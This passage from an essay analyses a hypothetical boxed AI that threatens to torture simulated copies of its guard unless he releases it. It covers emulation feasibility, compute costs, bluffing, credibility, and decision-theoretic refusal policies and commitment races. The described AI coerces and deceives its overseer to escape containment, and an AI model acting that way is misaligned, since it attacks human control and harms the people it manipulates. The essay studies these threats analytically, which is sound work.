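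Dave needs a stronger assumption than Elga's indifference principle, which doesn't cover these copies because their experiences don't feel just like the original's. He must assume that, before he considers the details of his past, he is equally likely to be anyone who is reading the threat. If the AI is running nine invented men, Dave starts with a 90% chance of being one of them. His memories lower that chance only if a real person is more likely to have them than the AI is to invent them. If invented pasts are as rich and varied as real ones, the chance stays at 90%. If a past like Dave's is nine times as common among real people as among invented ones, it falls to 50%.

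Dave may also find it hard to tell how detailed his memories are. People who are dreaming seldom notice that the house they are in has no upstairs. Similarly, a copy might feel sure that he remembers his school even if the AI supplied a classroom only when he tried to picture one, much as the diary model supplies a childhood.

But invented memories create a problem for the blackmailer. In a footnote, Elga assumes that Dr. Evil believes in technology that can duplicate memories but not in technology that can fabricate them, so Dr. Evil can still rely on his memories of the Force's honesty. Dave can't do the same if he takes seriously the possibility that he is a copy with invented memories. He remembers learning that the AI is trustworthy and that its hardware is powerful, but an AI that can invent memories of a childhood could have invented these memories too. The less closely the copies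 might resemble the original, the less reason Dave has to believe what the AI tells him.

Under EDT, a poor likeness makes the threat stronger. A man invented from scratch may not decide as the original Dave does, so his surrender is only weak evidence that the original has surrendered. If Dave thinks he is probably such a man, he has less reason to hold out for the sake of the world outside. The expected loss from yielding is then closer to (1 − *p*)*C* than to *C*.

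### What researchers can copy so far

To make a faithful copy, the AI would need to know how Dave's brain is wired. Researchers map a brain's wiring, its *connectome*, by fixing the brain chemically, removing it and cutting it into slices that are often tens of nanometers thick. They photograph the slices, usually with an electron microscope, and use software and human proofreaders to trace each neuron from slice to slice. As Zanichelli and colleagues point out, this destroys the brain, and researchers do it after death. Even if the method worked on a whole human brain, it would be useless for blackmail, because the person scanned would be dead and could not open the box.

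The method is also far from working on a whole human brain. According to the same report, complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Wiring alone would not be enough, because an emulation also needs to match how the neurons behave. Nobody has recorded the activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay from Asimov Press, predicts that its readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably in the next few decades but not in the next few years.

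The most advanced brain emulations so far are of fruit flies. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. The company had published its brain model, which came from earlier research, but not the new part that connected the brain to the body. Later, after a research institute released the connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Some viewers found this disturbing, and one suggested that people were torturing the flies.

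*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains why none of these flies is an upload. A connectome shows how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong each connection is, how long signals take to cross it, or how each cell responds electrically. Programmers have to guess these values, take them from other studies, or adjust them until the model behaves as intended. The fly that played Beat Saber had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw.

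In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading such behavior can be. They connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The result walked much like a real fly, although no animal has ever had that brain in that body. A simulation can therefore behave realistically without getting the biology right.

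The AI might try to prove its claim by showing Dave a transcript in which "Dave" begs for mercy in Dave's own style. The transcript would be evidence of a good imitation, but it wouldn't show that the AI had reproduced his brain or that anyone was suffering. Better emulations wouldn't by themselves show that anyone was suffering either. Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious, Zanichelli and colleagues leave the question aside, and the Asimov Press essay concedes that we don't yet understand how neurons' firing relates to consciousness.

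### What the copies would cost to run

Even if the AI knew everything it needed to about Dave's brain, it would still need enough computing power to run the copies. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared several ways of estimating how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does. He found estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible and thought 10<sup>15</sup> would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> at less than 10%. These figures are for matching the brain's performance on tasks, and copying a particular person, with his memories and feelings, might take more.

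At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running three million copies through the five minutes before Dave's decision takes

3,000,000 × 300 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

A thousand years is about 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, so torturing them all takes

3,000,000 × 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 10<sup>32</sup> operations.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, names SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in the world. Epoch AI projected that by July 2026 it would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion in *Largest AI Data Center* is 1,979 trillion operations per second for each H100, at low precision. That makes about 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second for the whole site, if every chip runs at its theoretical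 maximum. The AI would then need all of Colossus 2 for the following times:

| Operations per second for one copy | Five minutes for three million copies | A thousand years for three million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 4 seconds | 14 years |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 7 minutes | 1,400 years |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 11 hours | 140,000 years |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 13 years | 1.4 billion years |

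In every row, the torture takes about a hundred million times as much computation as the conversation, because a thousand years is about a hundred million times as long as five minutes. On the middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup>, the AI would need seven minutes of computing to give Dave good reason to doubt who he is. To carry out the threat, it would have to run the same machines until about the year 3400. They can draw about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average.

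These times will shrink as data centers grow. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, by about 2032 a single site could do in one year the work that would now take 1,400 years. But the ratio between the two costs would stay the same.

Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammal brains, and they estimate that a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes. At that rate, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. The largest memory they give for a current chip is 288 gigabytes. Even if Colossus 2 had that much for each of its 1.1 million H100-equivalents, it could hold only about 120 to 250 separate brains.

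The AI could save memory during the first five minutes, since perfect copies can share one stored wiring diagram as long as their brains have hardly changed. Years of torture would change each brain differently, so the AI would have to store each one separately. The punishment would therefore need even more computing resources compared with the conversation.

The AI can't avoid the problem by running one copy extremely fast. Colossus 2 could simulate a thousand years of a single copy's experience in only four hours if the chips could divide the work perfectly. But the copy's brain would have to run about 2.2 million times as fast as a normal one, so the chips would have to simulate each millisecond of its activity in less than half a billionth of a second. Light travels only about 14 centimeters in that time, while signals between the chips would have to cross a building.

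Dave can also switch the machine off. If he did so an hour after refusing, an AI running on Colossus 2 could have inflicted at most about 250 years of torture on all the copies together, compared with the three billion years it threatened. A boxed AI would probably have much less hardware. If each copy needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a thousand H100s could run about two thousand copies at normal speed, provided they had enough memory. If Dave knows what hardware is in the box, he can estimate roughly how large *N* could be.

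The AI also has a reason to hurry Dave, because it has to keep every copy running while he hesitates. If he goes home to sleep on the decision, the AI has to simulate the drive home and dinner with his family for each copy. The Force in Elga's story gives Dr. Evil only ten minutes.

### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

Suppose the AI has enough computing power to carry out the threat. It makes the threat to get out of the box. If Dave releases it, it has no need to torture anyone. If he refuses, torturing his copies won't open the box, and would take computing power that the AI could use to plan its next attempt.

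The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), treated this as the characteristic difficulty of making threats. Someone who makes a threat says he will do something he would rather not do when the time comes. To be believed, he has to make backing down worse for himself than going ahead, and his target has to know this before deciding. He might stake his reputation on carrying out the threat, for example, or give the decision to someone who will not relent.

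The AI needs a believable promise as well as a believable threat. A copy who yields escapes torture only if the AI then leaves him alone, and the original has to trust what the AI says it will do once it is free. If Dave thinks the AI would torture him anyway, the threat gives him no reason to yield.

An AI that valued torture for its own sake would have no trouble carrying out its threat. But it would also have a motive to torture the copies who yielded, so its promise to spare them would be hard to believe. For the threat to work, the AI has to be willing to torture those who refuse and spare those who yield.

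Elga's Force is in a better position than the AI to carry out its threat. It has one duplicate in a lab, torturing him would take little effort, and it may want other villains to believe its future letters. But once Dr. Evil has refused to surrender, torturing Dup won't save the Earth. If the lab is on Earth, Dr. Evil's bomb will soon kill the torturers and end the torture. Elga avoids the problem by stipulating that the Force never sends false messages.

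### Why it is cheaper to bluff

Dave knows about the copies only from what he reads on the screen, and he would read the same words if there were no copies. Only the original Dave's surrender helps the AI, and if he believes a bluff, he will open the box just as he would for a real threat.

The AI therefore has little reason to do more than bluff. It could run the copies for five minutes and then delete them, which would take 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or run them and torture the ones who refused, which would take about 10<sup>32</sup>. But the original would see no difference between either of these and a bluff, which takes almost no computation.

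If Dave sees this, his *q* should fall. His *s* should be low too. Even if he were sure he was a copy, he could reason that the AI has nothing to gain by torturing him, because nobody outside will ever find out whether it does.

How much this helps depends on how he gets from *q* to *p*. In the earlier example, with one chance in a thousand of a million copies, a Dave who followed CDT yielded under SIA and refused under SSA. That example assumed that the AI would certainly torture copies who refused. Once we include *s*, his expected loss under SIA is 0.999*s* if he refuses and still 0.1 if he yields, so he should refuse if he thinks the AI has less than about one chance in ten of following through. Under SSA he should refuse whatever the value of *s*.

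A boxed AI has a reason to run real copies only if Dave has some evidence of what it is doing. If he can't detect the copies, they can't affect whether he believes the threat, so the AI always does better to save the computing power. This remains true even if everyone expects boxed AIs to bluff and their threats stop working, so the problem doesn't correct itself.

Suppose Dave has a power meter that would show whether the machine was working hard enough to run the copies. (In practice, a meter could show only that the machine was busy, not what it was computing.) Suppose also that the AI values getting out a hundred times as much as the computing power needed to run the copies, and that Dave will yield unless he catches it bluffing. If there is a one in a hundred chance that he will check the meter, bluffing and running the copies are equally good for the AI. If the chance is higher, running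 them is better.

So the meter may bring the copies into existence, even though it looks like a safeguard. Two patterns can last. In one, Dave sometimes looks at the meter and otherwise yields, which gives the AI a reason to make its threat real. The copies are then usually real, so a Dave who fears being one is right to yield, and he has to look only often enough to discourage bluffing. In the other, he never looks and always refuses, so the AI has no reason to run any copies. Since there are none, he has nothing to find and is right to refuse.

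### What could make the threat believable

The AI could try to avoid the limits of its box by threatening Dave that if he refuses and it ever gets out another way, it will create and torture copies of him then. Once out, it would have more hardware, could find out far more about him, and would be hard to switch off. But it would have even less reason to follow through, since it would already be free.

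If Dave thinks there is a one in ten chance that the AI will escape without his help, and a one in a hundred chance that it would then carry out its threat, he should put the chance of both at one in a thousand. He can lower it further by destroying the machine. The AI might reply that other AIs with similar goals will punish him on its behalf. They too would gain nothing from punishing a past refusal, unless they expected the practice to frighten other people into releasing AIs like them.

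A threatener who expects to make more threats may carry one out to build a reputation for doing so. But Armstrong's AI needs to succeed only once. It would also have trouble building a reputation, because its victims are inside its own hardware. It could publish records of their torture, but it could forge those as easily as it could make an empty threat. If people believed the records, they would probably be quicker to switch it off.

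Schelling described another way to make a threat believable, which is to divide it into a series of small threats and carry out the first few. The AI could hurt each copy a little before asking for his answer. But a copy who felt the pain would know that he was a copy. The original would feel nothing, and if he knew that the AI was hurting every copy, he would know that he was the original. He could then refuse without fear for himself. To keep the original unsure whether he is a copy, the AI can give the copies only the evidence of its power that it can also give him, which is text.

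For the same reason, Dave can't settle whether he is a copy by challenging the AI to hurt him. If nothing happens, he may be the original, or he may be a copy whom the AI is leaving alone to keep him uncertain.

#### A trustworthy design

Armstrong stipulates that the AI is trustworthy by design, so it can't bluff. It also can't back down after a refusal, because then its statement that it would torture the copies would have been false. Its honesty therefore commits it to carrying out the threat, as a penalty for backing down does in Schelling's account.

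But an honest AI can promise only what it expects to be able to do. With Dave standing next to the power switch, it can truthfully say only that it will try to torture the copies for a thousand years, or that it will do so if nobody stops it. This gives Dave a reason to switch it off at once, at least if he is sure he is the original.

Dave should also ask how sure he is that the AI was designed to be honest. The people who designed it also made it willing to torture millions of people, which he presumably didn't expect. Suppose he was 99% sure that it was honest, and thought that an honest AI would have one chance in 10,000 of making a threat like this and a dishonest AI one chance in ten. By Bayes' theorem, once he has read the threat, he should be only about 9% sure that it is honest. The figures are invented, but the threat is evidence against the honesty that would make it believable.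 To keep trusting the AI, Dave would have to be nearly certain of its honesty beforehand or think that honest AIs often make such threats.

#### A proof that the target need not read

The AI could instead show Dave its program, with a proof that the program will torture the copies if he refuses. But Dave would have to follow a proof about a program much too long for him to read, and the AI is clever enough to hide a flaw in the proof. He would also need some way to know that the program he is shown is the one that is running.

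In the discussion of Armstrong's story, Wei Dai asked why anyone would work to verify a threatener's commitment when he would be better off if the threatener couldn't commit itself at all. A commitment that Dave doesn't know about can't influence him, so if checking the proof would make him yield, he seems better off not reading it. Schelling had similarly noticed that a person who can't receive messages may have an advantage because threats can't reach him.

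Someone answered that the AI might already have committed itself to carrying out the threat even if Dave refuses to look. Wei Dai agreed that a person who believed this would have a reason to look, but asked how anyone would believe it rather than the opposite. Dave hasn't verified the AI's commitment to punish people who don't look. If the AI offers to prove that too, he can ignore the second proof for the same reason as the first, and so on for any further proofs.

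The AI can escape this regress if Dave already knows about its commitment before he can look away. He might have helped write the program, for instance. Armstrong's stipulation has much the same effect, since it gives Dave the relevant knowledge before the conversation starts. A guard who knew nothing about the AI's design could ignore the proof.

If the guard already thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the threat is real, he will still think so after refusing to read the proof. Leaving it unread lets him avoid finding out that the threat is real, but he also gives up the chance of finding that the proof is faulty, which would reassure him.

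## Refusing as a policy

In reply to Armstrong's story, Yudkowsky said that he always presses the reset button in such situations, so he will never find himself in one. Wei Dai pointed out that the button might not save anybody, because the AI could have run and tortured its copies before it wrote anything. Yudkowsky answered that his policy doesn't depend on pressing the button in time, because an AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows that he will switch it off if it threatens him. The AI would gain nothing from the threat, so it has no reason to make it or carry it out.

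The calculations so far start after Dave has read the threat, but Yudkowsky's reply is about whether the AI sends it. Dave is protected if the AI predicts that he would refuse. The AI makes this prediction before it decides whether to send the threat, so it does not matter whether the button would stop the torture in time.

A more familiar reason for refusing blackmailers is that anyone who gives in once can expect another demand. A follower of CDT can accept that reason, but it helps Dave little, since the AI needs to get out only once. Yudkowsky's reason applies even to a threat that can't be repeated, as long as the threatener can predict its target. An AI that can make perfect copies of Dave can predict him very well, because it can ask a copy whether it would let the AI out. The AI's ability to copy Dave, which makes its threat frightening, therefore also makes a habit of refusing effective.

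### How accurate the AI has to be

Suppose the AI forecasts Dave's answer, is right with probability *a* whatever his answer would be, and threatens him only if it expects him to yield. Let *H* be the harm it does if he refuses, and *C* the loss from yielding, as before. If Dave is the kind of person who yields, the AI threatens him with probability *a*, so his expected loss is *aC*. If he is the kind who refuses, it threatens him only by mistake, and his expected loss is (1 − *a*)*H*. Refusing is the better policy if *aC* > (1 − *a*)*H*, which is the same as

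*a*/(1 − *a*) > *H*/*C*.

If *H* is a thousand times *C*, for example, *a* has to be greater than 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999:

| Harm from refusing, compared with yielding (*H*/*C*) | Accuracy above which refusing is the better policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 99.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

When *H* is smaller than *C*, Dave doesn't need this argument, because he should refuse even after the threat arrives. The argument matters to someone like the altruist who thinks that releasing the AI is a hundred times as bad as one copy's torture and that a million copies are at stake. For him *H* is 10,000 times *C*, so refusing is the better policy only if the AI mistakenly threatens a refuser in fewer than about one in 10,000 forecasts. The AI can make this requirement stricter by claiming to have more copies, if he believes it, so a policy of refusing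 doesn't solve Pascal's mugging.

An AI that has read thirty words from an ordinary man could hardly predict his answer this reliably. But it could do so without a model of his brain if his employer had trained every guard to press reset at the first threat and tested them on it each month. Refusing works as a policy only if the AI knows that the man will refuse, and a simple, public rule makes that easy to recognize.

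Some threateners may not forecast at all, or may ignore their forecasts. Against an AI that would have made its threat anyway, refusing prevents nothing, and Dave should simply compare *H* with *C*. He may not know in advance which kind of AI he will meet. Suppose a fraction *f* of AIs threaten everybody and the rest forecast perfectly. Someone who yields then always loses *C*, and someone who refuses loses *fH* on average, so refusing is better only if *f* is less than *C*/*H*. When *H* is a thousand times *C*, one reckless AI in a thousand is enough to cancel the advantage. (This treats *f* as fixed. If AIs become reckless because recklessness pays, there should be fewer reckless AIs in a world of refusers.)

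A refuser who receives a threat also learns something about the sender. Suppose one AI in a thousand threatens everybody, while the others threaten a refuser only by mistake, once in 10,000 times. About ten in eleven threats that reach a refuser then come from an AI that threatens everybody. Such an AI ignores how he would answer, so he has some reason to doubt that it studied him closely enough to copy him, and therefore to doubt that he is a copy.

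### Blackmail cases from decision theory

Simpler cases, without copies or torture, show where theories of rational choice disagree about refusing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes three such cases. Each involves an AI that trades on the stock market and an honest researcher who has its source code and can predict its behavior perfectly.

In *counterfactual blackmail*, a researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and an AI at least $150 million each. Once she releases the virus, it lies dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it from activating only by paying her $100 million. She is cautious, so she releases it only if she is sure the AI will pay.

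Suppose the AI finds that the virus is loose. Under both CDT and EDT it should pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus. If the AI had been built to refuse, she would not have released the virus, and the AI would have lost nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar case called *mechanical blackmail*. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, and she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who follows FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure led her to refuse whenever she received a blackmail letter. The blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal and never run the program, so the victim refuses even after the letter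 arrives.

This verdict depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. If she wrongly expects refusers to pay 0.09% of the time, they lose $900 on average, while those who pay lose $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. If her error rate is above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the victim would pay, but its other figures imply that this is a slip for 0.11%.)

Soares and Fallenstein's *evidential blackmail* problem separates EDT from the other theories. An AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal has hit a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay her $100 million if it received a certain message. She sends the message only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. She explains all this in the message and asks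 for the money.

Under EDT, the AI should pay, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, and $100 million is a smaller loss than $150 million. But the payment can't affect whether the scandal happened, so under CDT and FDT it should refuse. An AI that pays expects to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while one that refuses expects to lose 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's version, *XOR blackmail*, replaces the scandal with termites in the victim's house.

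This is not blackmail in the usual sense, because the researcher isn't threatening to cause a scandal. EDT recommends yielding only because yielding would be good news, as in the version of Armstrong's threat where the AI tortures its simulated beings whatever they answer. FDT gave Dave some reason to yield in that version if the beings were perfect copies, but it gives the stock trader none, because the trader's answer doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

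#### Resolving to refuse after the model exists

In counterfactual blackmail, an agent that follows CDT would willingly commit to refusing before the researcher gets its code. Soares and Fallenstein therefore consider a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a policy instead of a single act. That agent refuses to pay because refusing is the better policy.

It still fails in *retro blackmail*, where the researcher already has a copy of the AI's original code, and the AI can rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. If the AI reasons causally, it concludes that rewriting itself now can't affect what the researcher sees in the old code, and if she releases the virus anyway, it would rather be free to pay. Depending on what it expects the old code to do, it might even give up $49 million to avoid becoming an AI that refuses. Under UDT, the AI takes into account that the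 old code reasons as it does. If it decides to rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher can work that out from the old code, so she doesn't release the virus.

Dave may be in the same position. The AI could have modeled him from emails he wrote years before he thought about blackmail. Deciding today to always refuse wouldn't change those emails or the model, so under CDT the decision comes too late to deter this AI. Under FDT and UDT it can still deter the AI, but only if the model captures how Dave would reason once he thought about blackmail. A model that recorded only that he was timid would not capture that reasoning.

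### When the reader may be the forecast

Soares and Fallenstein remark that an agent who chooses by policy acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only the blackmailer's prediction of it. This just describes how a stock-trading program calculates, but it may be literally true of Dave if the AI forecasts his answer by running a conscious copy of him. Neal argued the same about the participant in Newcomb's problem.

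If the AI threatens the original only after a copy has yielded, a copy can prevent the threat by refusing. In Armstrong's story, by contrast, a copy's answer affects only the copy.

Suppose the AI runs one such copy, does nothing to him afterwards, and threatens the original only if the copy yields. Suppose too that Dave would care about the outside world even if he were the copy. If he is confident that he will refuse, he can infer from the threat that he is almost certainly the copy, since the original would never receive it. He should then refuse even under CDT, because his refusal *causes* the AI to leave the original alone.

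If Dave expects to yield, the copy and the original both read the threat, and he should think that he is equally likely to be either. If he is the copy, refusing saves *C*, because the original would otherwise give in. If he is the original, refusing saves *C* but costs *H*. His expected gain from refusing is

½*C* + ½(*C* − *H*) = *C* − *H*/2.

Under CDT, a man who means to yield should therefore switch to refusing only if *H* is less than 2*C*, so he still yields when *H* is a thousand times *C*. The possibility that he is the forecast thus supports a decision to refuse that he has already made, but it doesn't persuade him to refuse if he means to yield. FDT compares the two policies as wholes. If everyone who uses his decision procedure yields, the loss is *C*, and if everyone refuses, there is no loss.

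All this assumes that the model the AI uses for its forecast is conscious. If the model feels nothing, Dave knows that he isn't the model, and CDT gives him no reason to think about what the model will answer, although FDT still does.

The case for refusing also assumes that the AI won't torture a copy that refuses. Yudkowsky's policy protects the original from threats, but not the copies an AI runs to find out what the policy is. The AI has nothing to gain by torturing them once it knows the policy. But if Dave thinks it would torture them anyway, and that he may be a copy, refusing exposes him to torture and, if he is selfish, gets him nothing in return.

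One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's story argued that if the copies matter enough to burden Dave's conscience, they also matter enough to have a vote. If Dave refuses and the copies are perfect, they all refuse too, so the vote is unanimous. The argument has some force if each copy refused knowing that he might be the one to suffer, but much less if each refused only because he was sure he was the original.

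#### Copying people who would give in

Another participant suggested that the AI might respond to Yudkowsky's policy by instead simulating a great many people who closely resemble him but would not press the reset button.

If the AI simulates only people who yield, a man who presses the button learns that he isn't one of them. Before he presses it he may be less sure, since they could all remember resolving to press it too. But if the AI spares those who yield, as Armstrong's AI promises to, hardly any of them will suffer. If it tortures them whatever they answer, yielding won't help a follower of CDT who fears he is one of them. For a follower of EDT the threat backfires, because refusing is good evidence that he isn't one of them.

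The remaining threat is against hostages much like him, and he may care about them a great deal. The policy of refusing can cover hostages as well, because whether the AI has a reason to take them depends on how it predicts *he* will answer, even if the hostages would have answered differently.

### The person who already has the letter

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz argues that a good policy of refusing doesn't make it rational to refuse once a threat has arrived. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should refuse, because people who refuse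 seldom receive such demands. Schwarz objects that you have already received one, so you can no longer avoid it.

He concedes that this won't move anyone who disagrees, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The two sides also measure success differently. Yudkowsky and Soares count the blackmail that an agent avoids by being disposed to refuse. Schwarz prefers to compare agents who face the same decision, however they came to face it, and among people who already hold the letter, those who pay do better. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average than selfish followers of CDT, but he doesn't think the average settles which choice is rational. (Parfit had likewise argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally.)

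In an example from a later discussion on LessWrong, you have more to lose by refusing. An emperor enjoys watching his bear chase people. You would have only a 25% chance of escaping if you ran, so you tell him that you will stand still and spoil the chase. He can tell from your face, with 99% accuracy, whether you mean it. He says that he would have let you go if you had meant it, and releases the bear.

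People who would stand still survive 99% of the time, because he usually believes them and lets them go, while people who would run survive only about 26% of the time. So it is much better to be someone who would stand still. But once the bear is on its way, standing still means certain death, and all but the firmest believers in policies would find something wrong with that.

Defenders of FDT reply that a policy can't protect someone who plans to abandon it if it fails, since an accurate predictor will detect the plan. This is true, and it explains why a refuser can't simply make an exception for the bear, but it doesn't show that making the exception would be irrational for someone who found that he could. Schwarz also notes the oddity that most of the value FDT assigns to refusing comes from situations in which no letter arrives and there is nothing to refuse.

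Another of his cases suggests that FDT makes the right choice depend on too much besides the agent's own dispositions. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If not having children were the right choice under FDT, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. Under FDT he should therefore have children and be miserable, although he already exists and nothing he does will change that.

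In the comments on Schwarz's article, a reader passed on a reply from LessWrong that the person holding the letter might be a hypothetical version of himself whom the blackmailer is considering, and that if he refuses, he very probably is. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

That is a good answer to an ordinary blackmailer, whose thoughts about Schwarz don't contain anybody who could wonder whether he is real. Dave can't give the same answer if the AI makes its forecasts by running conscious copies of him. He may then be one of the copies, and he doesn't need a special theory of choice to think so. If the forecasts aren't conscious, Schwarz's objection applies fully to Dave.

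Schwarz also suggests discouraging blackmail by changing what an agent wants instead of how it chooses. A person with enough pride would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay her, so refusing is his best choice even under CDT, and blackmailers who know this leave him alone. This may be enough for ordinary blackmail. It is less reliable against Armstrong's AI, because the person's pride has to outweigh the threatened harm, and the AI can increase that harm by adding copies.

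### The race to commit first

Yudkowsky's reply assumes that the AI adapts to Dave. If Dave adapts to the AI instead, the AI has the advantage. A small model of blackmail, which Yudkowsky presented at a workshop and Armstrong described in 2010, shows this.

A baron and a countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 if it became known. The countess can pay the baron 10. He has four possible tactics, depending on what he would do if she paid and if she didn't:

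| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Baron's result | Countess's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Keeps quiet | Talks | Pay | +10 | −10 |
| Not a word | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-blackmail | Talks | Keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Talks | Talks | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |

The baron works out how the countess would reply to each tactic and chooses the tactic that suits him best. She treats his choice as fixed and gives her best reply. So he blackmails her, and she pays. Talking would ruin him too, but that doesn't matter to him because he doesn't expect to have to talk. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace, and his calculation would be the same.

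If the countess has instead settled on never paying, and the baron takes her tactic as given, he keeps quiet, because talking would lose him 100 and gain him nothing. The model therefore shows that a baron can blackmail a countess who adapts to him. They can't both wait for the other to settle on a tactic, and the model leaves open why she should be the one to adapt.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this gives agents a dangerous incentive to commit early. He calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about, since they threaten whenever it pays and usually give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it before either sees the other do it, they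 crash.

In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent commits "first" if it commits before it learns what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time. This makes it risky to think longer about a rival, because the agent may discover a commitment that it then has to adapt to. It may therefore commit itself while it still understands very little.

He imagines two advanced AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. They use different formulas for a fair bargain, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying. When they meet years later, their resolutions commit them to a war. Dave and a boxed AI could have a similar disagreement if the AI thought it had a right to be free and that keeping it in the box was the original act of bullying.

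Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent that sees the danger may not wait, because all agents would be better off if they all waited, but each does better individually by committing sooner. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, partly because people find it hard to bind themselves and have reputations to protect. An AI might commit itself just by changing its code, but he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

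The race to commit weakens the case for refusing, because a threatener can use the same argument and the structure of the situation alone does not favor the target. Dave reasons that if he refuses no matter what, AIs that predict his behavior will not threaten him. An AI can reason that if it punishes refusers no matter what, people who predict its behavior will yield. If both follow this reasoning, the AI tortures the copies and Dave switches it off, which is the worst result for everyone.

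Dave may have one advantage over the countess. Wei Dai's point about unread proofs suggests that a target who doesn't check a threatener's commitments has little reason to adapt to them, unless he already believes in them, as Dave does in Armstrong's story.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this kind of ignorance as a general solution to commitment races for artificial superintelligence (ASI). An agent would resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that, if both sides race and their commitments conflict a little, the method might still keep the conflict from becoming a disaster.

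Even if every agent could commit without first learning what the others would do, their commitments might conflict. An AI could resolve to punish refusers before it has modeled Dave, and Dave could resolve to press reset before he has heard from the AI. Neither would have influenced the other's decision, but the AI would still torture the copies and Dave would still shut it down.

### Telling blackmail from trade

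Yudkowsky thought the right rule was obviously to ignore blackmail and accept trades that benefit both sides, but he was not sure how to derive it from his theory. Applying the rule also requires distinguishing blackmail from such trades, and a threat and an offer can sound exactly alike.

Someone replied by describing an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and then offers to stop for good in exchange for something. If it began the torture to put pressure on Dave, he should refuse the offer, because AIs that expected him to refuse would have had no reason to begin. If it began because it enjoys torture, his refusal would not have prevented it. The offer then gives each side something it wants, and he should consider it on its merits.

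A rough test for telling blackmail from trade is whether carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off than if it had never approached its target. By this test, a bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying is trading, because it wants either the payments or the house. Armstrong's AI is blackmailing Dave if torturing his copies would only use up its computing power.

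A genuine trade can still be a bad one. If the AI that enjoys torture asks for its freedom, Dave would be releasing a torturer, and *C* would include whatever it did next. If it asked for something harmless, such as a supply of crossword puzzles, he would have good reason to agree.

The AI has a reason to lie about its motive, because the motive determines whether people refuse. It could also change its motive. An AI that expected people to refuse blackmail but trade with sadists might rewrite itself to enjoy torture, and could then truthfully say that it does. To cover this case, the rule has to count an agent as a blackmailer if it acquired its tastes in order to exert pressure. Dave would then need to know the AI's history as well as its present motives. Kokotajlo's agents, who ignore how their options came about, couldn't apply such a rule.

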